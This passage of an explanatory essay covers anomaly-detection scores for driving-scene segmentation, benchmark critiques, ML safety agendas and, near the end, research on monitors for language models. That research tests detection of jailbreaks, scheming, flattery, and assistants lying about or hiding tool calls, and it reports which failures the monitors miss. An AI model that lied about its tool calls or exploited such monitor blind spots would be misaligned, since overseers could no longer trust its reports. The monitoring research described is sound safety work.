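Jung and colleagues found a different weakness in MaxLogit. In their network, the typical range of top logits differed between predicted classes. An unknown object misclassified as road could have a higher top logit than a real train, so MaxLogit could give the train the higher anomaly score.

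Their solution was to compare each pixel with others of the same predicted class. Let L be the pixel's top logit and c its predicted class, and let μ_c and σ_c be the mean and standard deviation of the top logits of all training pixels that the network assigned to that class. The standardized max logit is:

S = (L − μ_c) / σ_c

The anomaly score is −S. As an invented example, suppose the top logit averages 20 for road pixels and 10 for train pixels, both with a standard deviation of 2. A box on the road that the network labels "road" with a top logit of 14 gets S = −3. A real train pixel with a top logit of 9 gets S = −0.5. MaxLogit would flag the train pixel first, whereas the standardized score would flag the box first.

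Two further steps adjust the scores using neighboring pixels. Boundary suppression works inward in four rounds, replacing scores near a border between predicted classes with an average of nearby scores from outside the border zone. Smoothing then blends each score with those around it. Neither step requires retraining or outlier data. Together with the standardization, they raise processing time from about 61 to 75 milliseconds per image.

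The table gives results on the 100 public validation images of Fishyscapes Lost & Found, the part with real obstacles.

| Score | AUROC | AUPR | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 87.0% | 6.0% | 45.6% |
| MaxLogit | 92.0% | 18.8% | 38.1% |
| Standardized | 96.5% | 27.6% | 15.5% |
| Standardized, with boundary suppression | 96.8% | 31.6% | 14.6% |
| Standardized, with both steps | 96.9% | 36.6% | 14.5% |

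Most of the fall in FPR95 comes from standardization. Boundary suppression lowers it by only about one more point, which suggests that borders were not the main source of false alarms at that threshold. When Jung and colleagues applied the two extra steps to plain MaxLogit, FPR95 rose by 2.6 points, presumably because averaging across classes combines scores on different scales.

They also measured how much false alarms damage the segmentation. They set each detector's threshold to catch 95% of the anomalous pixels, then used its output to override the network's labels on ordinary Cityscapes images. Without a detector, the network scored 80.3% on mean intersection over union, a standard measure of how well the predicted regions match the true ones. The score fell to 19.2% and 26.2% with the older detectors, MSP and MaxLogit, and to 68.7% with their full method.

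The improvement was smaller on Road Anomaly, a set of 60 varied web images. AUPR rose only from MaxLogit's 24.4% to 25.8%, although FPR95 fell from 64.9% to 49.7%. Jung and colleagues warn that smoothing may erase obstacles as small as noise.

### Objections to the benchmark

Chan and colleagues built SegmentMeIfYouCan partly because they found CAOS inadequate. They argue that synthetic images do not represent what happens on real roads, that three classes are too few, and that BDD-Anomaly contains labeling mistakes. CAOS also has no public leaderboard, and its test labels are public, so researchers can tune their methods to its anomalies.

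The last point is hard to answer. The complaint about diversity is weaker because, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out, three classes can still include thousands of different bicycles and motorcycles. Chan and colleagues write that BDD-Anomaly has a limited range of scenes, but their comparison table lists 810 different scenes in its 810 images, in clear weather, rain and snow and at night. The anomaly dataset Chan and colleagues made has more kinds of object (26) but only 100 images.

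Hendrycks and colleagues concede that objects in StreetHazards may be the wrong size or appear in unlikely places. This could make the test either too easy or too hard. A whale in the street may be easy to detect because it is so unfamiliar, but a refrigerator at the wrong scale may be harder to notice than a real one.

A more serious problem in practice is that they calculated each measure separately for every image and averaged the results, because the pixels of the whole test set would not fit in memory. FPR95 therefore uses a new threshold for each image, chosen with knowledge of where the anomaly is. Suppose normal pixels score up to 3 in a daytime image and up to 6 at night, and the anomalies score 4 and 7. Each image on its own gives a perfect result, but a single threshold low enough to catch the daytime anomaly would also flag any normal pixels at night that score above 4. A car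 needs a threshold set in advance, so the published 14.0% is probably optimistic. Chan and colleagues apply each threshold to all the images.

Buildings and streets in the StreetHazards test towns may look unlike those in the three training towns. Because of this covariate shift, a detector may flag an ordinary wall, which the benchmark counts as an error. The difficulty is realistic, since cars do enter unfamiliar towns, but a low score could mean either that the detector misses strange objects or that it flags ordinary walls that look unfamiliar. Running the detector in the same towns without the inserted objects would help to separate the two causes.

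CAOS grades the whole scene, which makes it stricter in this respect than some other benchmarks. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (2026) points out that standard driving benchmarks often ignore everything outside the road area, which hides false alarms on buildings, vegetation and sky. SegmentMeIfYouCan excludes that area in its obstacle images, but not in its anomaly images, where strange objects can appear anywhere.

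### Scores since then

Researchers now mostly compare new methods on other benchmarks. Wizwand's *Anomaly Detection on StreetHazards*, an online list of published results, has no entry later than November 2022. cDNP, which compares each pixel's features with those of training pixels and needs no outlier data, ranks first with an average precision of 46.2%. That is more than four times MaxLogit's original 10.6%, but cDNP also used a newer network, so the choice of anomaly score accounts for only part of the gain.

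On BDD-Anomaly, *Open-World Semantic Segmentation with Sensitivity Modeling* (Varvarigos, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki, 2026) reports an AUPR of 44.3%, an AUROC of 65.8% and an FPR95 of 64.9%. One of the network's three output branches models the known classes, another separates known from unknown features, and the third detects irregular local texture. Training used no separate outlier dataset, but it did use unlabeled regions of the training images and artificial anomalies made by cutting and pasting patches.

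Those figures are not comparable with the 2022 ones. The AUPR is eight times MaxLogit's, but the AUROC is 27 points lower and the FPR95 is more than four times as high. Varvarigos and colleagues describe a set of 1,935 images instead of 810, and a much larger share of its pixels probably counts as anomalous.

Results for their baseline, ContMAV, also suggest that versions of BDD-Anomaly differ. They measured its FPR95 at 67.4%, but *Open-World Semantic Segmentation Including Class Similarity* (2024), which introduced ContMAV, reports that it beat every baseline on BDD-Anomaly, including one with an FPR95 of 16.6%. *Prior2Former* (2025) uses yet another version, with only motorcycles and bicycles held out and a different set of labels. The original researchers could not redistribute the BDD100K images, so Hendrycks's code page for the project, *Scaling OOD Detection*, provides labels for others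 to match to the images themselves. This may have contributed to the number of versions.

Scores have risen a lot on the benchmarks that replaced CAOS. On Road Anomaly, Jung and colleagues had reached an average precision of 25.8%. *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* (2025) ranks OoDDINO first on the same benchmark, with an average precision of 95.2% and an FPR95 of 2.1%. The best method that needs no extra training is cDNP, with an average precision of 85.6% and an FPR95 of 9.8%.

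Many of the leading methods train on outliers. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025) describes one that pastes objects from COCO into Cityscapes scenes and trains the network to make low-confidence predictions for those pixels. Retraining can harm the network's performance on known classes, so a later method, RPL, freezes the network and trains only a small added module. *OoDDINO* (2025) uses RPL as its baseline, so its results probably depend on outlier data too.

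Training may not require real outlier images. Rai, Mancini and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Stream Adapters for Open-Set Segmentation in Driving Scenes*, trained with unlabeled regions and artificial outliers from a generative model. Their method averaged 86.4% AUPR and 8.7% FPR95 over Fishyscapes, SegmentMeIfYouCan and Road Anomaly. Like several other recent methods, it predicts whole regions and then scores them, instead of scoring every pixel separately. Li and colleagues describe Mask2Anomaly, an earlier method of this type, as a way to reduce false alarms at object borders.

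The same detector can get very different scores on the same benchmark in different papers. On Fishyscapes Lost & Found, Jung and colleagues reported an average precision of 6.0% for MSP and 36.6% for the full version of their own method, standardized max logits. *OoDDINO* reverses the order, with 40.3% for MSP and 22.7% for standardized max logits. The networks or test images may differ, so a ranking compiled from several papers is weak evidence about which anomaly score is better.

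## What can such detectors contribute to machine learning safety?

An anomaly score makes a system safer only if a person or a fallback procedure can act on the alarm. Dan Hendrycks and Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote the detector paper, also helped to write *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), a research agenda that sets out what such alarms are for. It divides the field into four areas. Robustness research is meant to make models withstand attackers and rare events. Monitoring research is meant to detect hazards, misuse and unexpected abilities. Alignment research is meant to produce models that pursue human values, which are hard to specify. Systemic safety covers a model's surroundings, such as computer security and the decisions of the institutions that use it.

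In the agenda, anomaly detection is part of monitoring and has two main uses. The first is to warn human operators of hazards. The researchers expect that organizations as cautious as a nuclear power plant or an air traffic control center may operate powerful AI systems, and their staff would need such warnings. The second is to detect new kinds of misuse, which malicious users have a reason to try because familiar tricks are easier to recognize and block. An alarm could trigger a fail-safe and send the case to a person.

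The agenda also calls for detectors that catch most anomalies with few false alarms, because people who receive too many false alarms stop responding to them (alarm fatigue). Detectors should also help locate an anomaly and explain how it arose, and distinguish harmless anomalies from dangerous ones. They may also face opponents who use machine learning to avoid detection.

Hendrycks and colleagues cite this agenda in the 2022 paper and call OOD detection an "important component of ML Safety". The agenda doesn't cite the paper, though it includes thanks to two of the paper's other authors, Basart and Mazeika, for feedback. Its references on OOD detection include the MSP baseline and outlier exposure. The paper's first version is from 2019, so the agenda cannot have prompted the project.

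### An older version of the concern

Amodei, Olah and colleagues, including Steinhardt, had discussed this problem earlier in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). One of their examples is a cleaning robot that learned its job on factory floors. In an office, it might use chemicals that are too harsh, or try to wash a pet with soap. The paper's main concern is systems that are confident when they are wrong. A medical classifier might give a wrong diagnosis so confidently that nobody checks it. A safety check that relies on a trained model, such as a vision system that judges whether a route is clear, could fail without warning.

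"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) sets two requirements for a model that meets data unlike its training data. The model should often perform well, and it should detect when it is performing badly. The second requirement is close to OOD detection but not identical, since a model can misjudge a familiar object or handle an unfamiliar one correctly. Yang and colleagues found that MSP was better than MaxLogit at detecting a classifier's errors of all kinds, so MSP, the older baseline, may be the better choice for meeting this requirement.

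Amodei and colleagues also discuss what should happen after an alarm. Asking a person is the natural response, but there may be no time to ask, and in complex tasks the right question may be unclear. A robot could instead gather more information, such as by moving closer to a speaker it cannot hear well. Amodei and colleagues knew of no work that combined OOD detection with methods for switching to a cautious policy. The 2022 paper does not fill this gap, because its experiments evaluate only anomaly scores.

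*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes the 2021 agenda as broader than the 2016 paper because it adds monitoring and systemic effects to alignment and robustness.

### How far MaxLogit meets the demands

| Demand in the 2021 agenda | What the 2022 paper provides |
|---|---|
| High recall, few false alarms | A cheap score that beats MSP in most tests but still raises many false alarms |
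| Location of the anomaly | A score for every pixel of a road scene |
| Explanation of how it arose | Nothing |
| Sorting nuisances from dangers | Nothing |
| Resistance to an opponent | No test |

The most immediate problem is that MaxLogit and MSP both raise so many false alarms that an operator would soon learn to ignore either detector. With the ImageNet classifier and a threshold that catches 95% of anomalies, MaxLogit wrongly flags 56% of ordinary images when the anomalies are textures, and 59% and 63% when they are scenes from two other datasets. The figures for MSP are 68%, 64% and 66%.

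MaxLogit does better on one failure described in the agenda, where detectors for large images could not reliably recognize even random noise. For noise in which every pixel value is randomly one of two extremes, MaxLogit cuts the false alarm rate from 21% to 4%.

The score gives little information about cause or danger. An operator can use it to see which known class came closest, but not why the input looks strange. An unfamiliar paper bag and an unfamiliar piece of fallen machinery could get the same score. A working anomaly detector should give a low score to a child running into the road, because the sight is familiar to a driving system, so other parts of the system have to judge danger.

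None of the test anomalies came from someone trying to evade the detector, which is a serious gap if the detector is meant to catch misuse. An attacker who can see the network's weights could probably evade MaxLogit easily, since they only have to alter the image until one logit is high.

### The objection that classifiers answer the wrong question

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a better score cannot fix detectors of this type. A classifier trained to separate cars from trucks learns the features that tell those two apart, but training doesn't require it to learn what distinguishes both from a dog. Its logits reflect uncertainty between the known classes, not whether the input is new. A small network that Li, Lu and colleagues trained on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks with about the same confidence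 as real trucks.

If they are right, familiar images that are hard to label will cause false alarms, and unfamiliar images that resemble a known class will go undetected. They tested both predictions.

For the first, they used ordinary ImageNet images that human annotators had given several valid labels. Detectors had to distinguish these from the new objects in ImageNet-OOD. The logit-based scores reached an AUROC of only about 60%, not far above guessing. Yang and colleagues had measured 80.5% for MaxLogit when it had to distinguish the same anomalies from the full range of ordinary images, though on other networks.

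This test is directly relevant to MaxLogit, which was meant to handle images whose probability is split among several classes. Li and colleagues report the 60% for the logit-based scores as a group and give no separate number for MaxLogit in their discussion, so it may have done somewhat better than MSP, but it evidently did not remove the problem. Vaze and colleagues point out that training on uncertain images favors smaller features. This is a possible reason, because an ambiguous image can then have a low top logit too.

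To test the second prediction, Li and colleagues used the "striped" class from the Textures dataset. Every logit-based score performed at about chance, because the networks were as confident on striped images as on ordinary ones. In the 2022 paper, MaxLogit had an AUROC of 87% on Textures as a whole. A detector with a good average can therefore miss one kind of anomaly almost completely, although Li and colleagues presumably chose stripes because they are a bad case.

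They also tested 14 networks on three sets of anomalies. Under the other definition of FPR95, which counts missed anomalies, the average exceeded 60% for every logit-based score, including MaxLogit. The table shows results for a standard network and for the largest of the 14, DINOv2 ViT-G/14, a Vision Transformer pre-trained on internet-scale data.

| Network | Anomalies | MSP | MaxLogit |
|---|---|---|---|
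| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-OOD | 77.4% | 80.4% |
| ResNet-50 | Textures | 66.2% | 54.4% |
| ResNet-50 | iNaturalist | 70.3% | 70.0% |
| ViT-G/14 | ImageNet-OOD | 56.2% | 44.8% |
| ViT-G/14 | Textures | 48.0% | 34.4% |

MaxLogit performs clearly better with the larger network, and it outperforms MSP on ImageNet-OOD only with that network. It still misses nearly half of the new objects.

To estimate how much of this error a better score could remove, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both ordinary images and anomalies. A real detector can't be trained this way because the anomalies aren't known in advance. Even with the largest network, this classifier's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was more than five points below perfect. They call the remaining error irreducible, which is slightly too strong because a nonlinear classifier might find differences that a linear one misses.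 The best of six real detectors, including MaxLogit, always did worse than the linear classifier, so the features held information about novelty that none of the detectors used.

### How strong is the objection?

Li and colleagues concede that pre-training on many classes generally helps. Across 54 networks, detection with MSP mostly improved as ImageNet accuracy rose. It jumped for networks pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, but those networks had already seen the supposedly new objects, because the ImageNet-OOD images come from ImageNet-21K. Hendrycks and colleagues had made the same complaint about earlier tests of Vision Transformers. Broad pre-training is still useful in practice because it leaves fewer things unfamiliar, but the resulting gains are weaker evidence of how a detector handles the things that remain unfamiliar.

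The alternative that Li and colleagues recommend is to estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. Their own mathematics shows why this is difficult. Let p(x) be the probability density of ordinary data at x, and p(x | OOD) the density of anomalies. By Bayes' rule, the chance that x is an anomaly rises with the ratio

p(x | OOD) / p(x)

so knowing p(x) is not enough. In their example, ordinary data follow a normal distribution with mean 0, anomalies follow one with mean 2, and both have variance 1. The ratio is then exp(2x − 2). It is about 55 at x = 3 and about 0.0003 at x = −3. A detector that flags whatever is improbable among ordinary data would treat these two points as equally suspicious. To rank them correctly, it has to know on which side the anomalies lie.

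Nobody knows in advance what unforeseen anomalies will look like, so every detector relies on some assumption about them. MaxLogit relies on the assumption that their highest logit will be low. The objection shows that this assumption can fail badly, but detectors that use features instead of logits also rely on assumptions that can fail. In one test, a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks produced nearly the same features for dogs as for cats, and the Mahalanobis detector reached an AUROC of only 53.7%.

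Hendrycks and colleagues offer MaxLogit as a baseline and say that results on their road scenes are "still lacking". *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* describes safety as several imperfect layers of protection, each of which stops some of what the others miss. The objection is close to decisive against relying on MaxLogit alone, but weaker against using such a detector as one layer, provided that it catches failures the other layers miss and that people have the resources to check its alarms. Hendrycks and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

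### Monitoring language models

The best test of the layered approach comes from language models. A common safeguard for them is a guard model, such as Llama Guard or gpt-oss-safeguard, which is a separate model that reads a conversation and classifies it as safe or unsafe. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) count constitutional classifiers among the most promising defenses against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training. These classifiers learn from artificial examples based on written rules. An OOD detector differs from these monitors in that it flags unfamiliar content rather than unsafe content.

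Feng and colleagues tested whether adding the second kind of check helps. They trained guard models on data that left out seven types of failure, then tested them on those types. For one type, the training data contained only tool calls that worked, while in the test the assistant falsely claimed that a failed call had succeeded. The guard model usually failed to flag this. The researchers added two OOD scores, the Mahalanobis distance of the guard model's internal activations from those for safe conversations, and perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. They set every threshold to flag 1% of ordinary safe conversations.

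| Test set | Guard model | With Mahalanobis | With both scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Attempts to control the user | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Lying about tool calls | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hiding tool calls | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| False alarms on harmless Swahili | 0.0% | 98.4% | 97.8% |

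The published averages, 38.8% for the guard model and 45.7% with both scores, also include a familiar kind of unsafe conversation. For only the seven unforeseen types, recall rises from about 31% to 39%. Most of that gain comes from jailbreaks and scheming, while lies about tools and insecure code still go almost entirely undetected. Feng and colleagues suggest that a model's internal representations can lose distinctions that did not matter in training. Li and colleagues found much the same weakness in image classifiers.

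Nearly every harmless Swahili conversation raised an alarm because the language was new to the detector. Adding 20 Swahili examples to the detector's reference data cut the false alarms to 7.6% without lowering average recall. This fix needs few examples, but someone has to notice each new kind of harmless input and confirm that it is harmless.

*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) treats safety itself as an OOD problem. The researchers collected about 40,000 safe prompts and converted them into numerical representations with three text models. Their detector, trained without harmful examples, checks where a new prompt lies relative to its nearest safe neighbors and flags it if the pattern is unusual. On two collections of offensive language, it caught 95% of the harmful prompts while wrongly flagging 2.0% and 3.5% of the safe ones, compared with 75.2% and 61.7% for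 the best competing system.

These results may overstate how well the method recognizes harm. The safe prompts and the offensive texts came from different collections, so the detector could partly be recognizing the source, as Yang and colleagues suspected of image detectors. In the method's favor, Ganguly and colleagues report far fewer wrongful refusals on a benchmark designed to measure them. Their premise that harmful prompts must deviate from natural language is less convincing, because a dangerous request can be polite and plainly worded. In three of the test sets that Feng and colleagues used, the prompts were ordinary and only the assistant's answers were bad.

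In computer vision, researchers now use language models to guess what anomalies might be. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes a method called EOE that uses a language model's knowledge to improve detection without any real outlier data. Another approach trains with related classes as stand-ins for unknown ones.

MaxLogit has no visible role in the new monitors. Feng and colleagues trace perplexity-based detection partly to Hendrycks and Gimpel's 2016 baseline, and Ganguly and colleagues cite outlier exposure, another method from Hendrycks's work. Li and colleagues did test MaxLogit on BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. MaxLogit failed to flag 95.0% of examples from one unfamiliar dataset and 88.4% from a second, while MSP missed 95.6% and 82.6%. The first dataset poses the same task with sentences from image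 captions, so BART may have handled many of those examples correctly, in which case missing them would do little harm.
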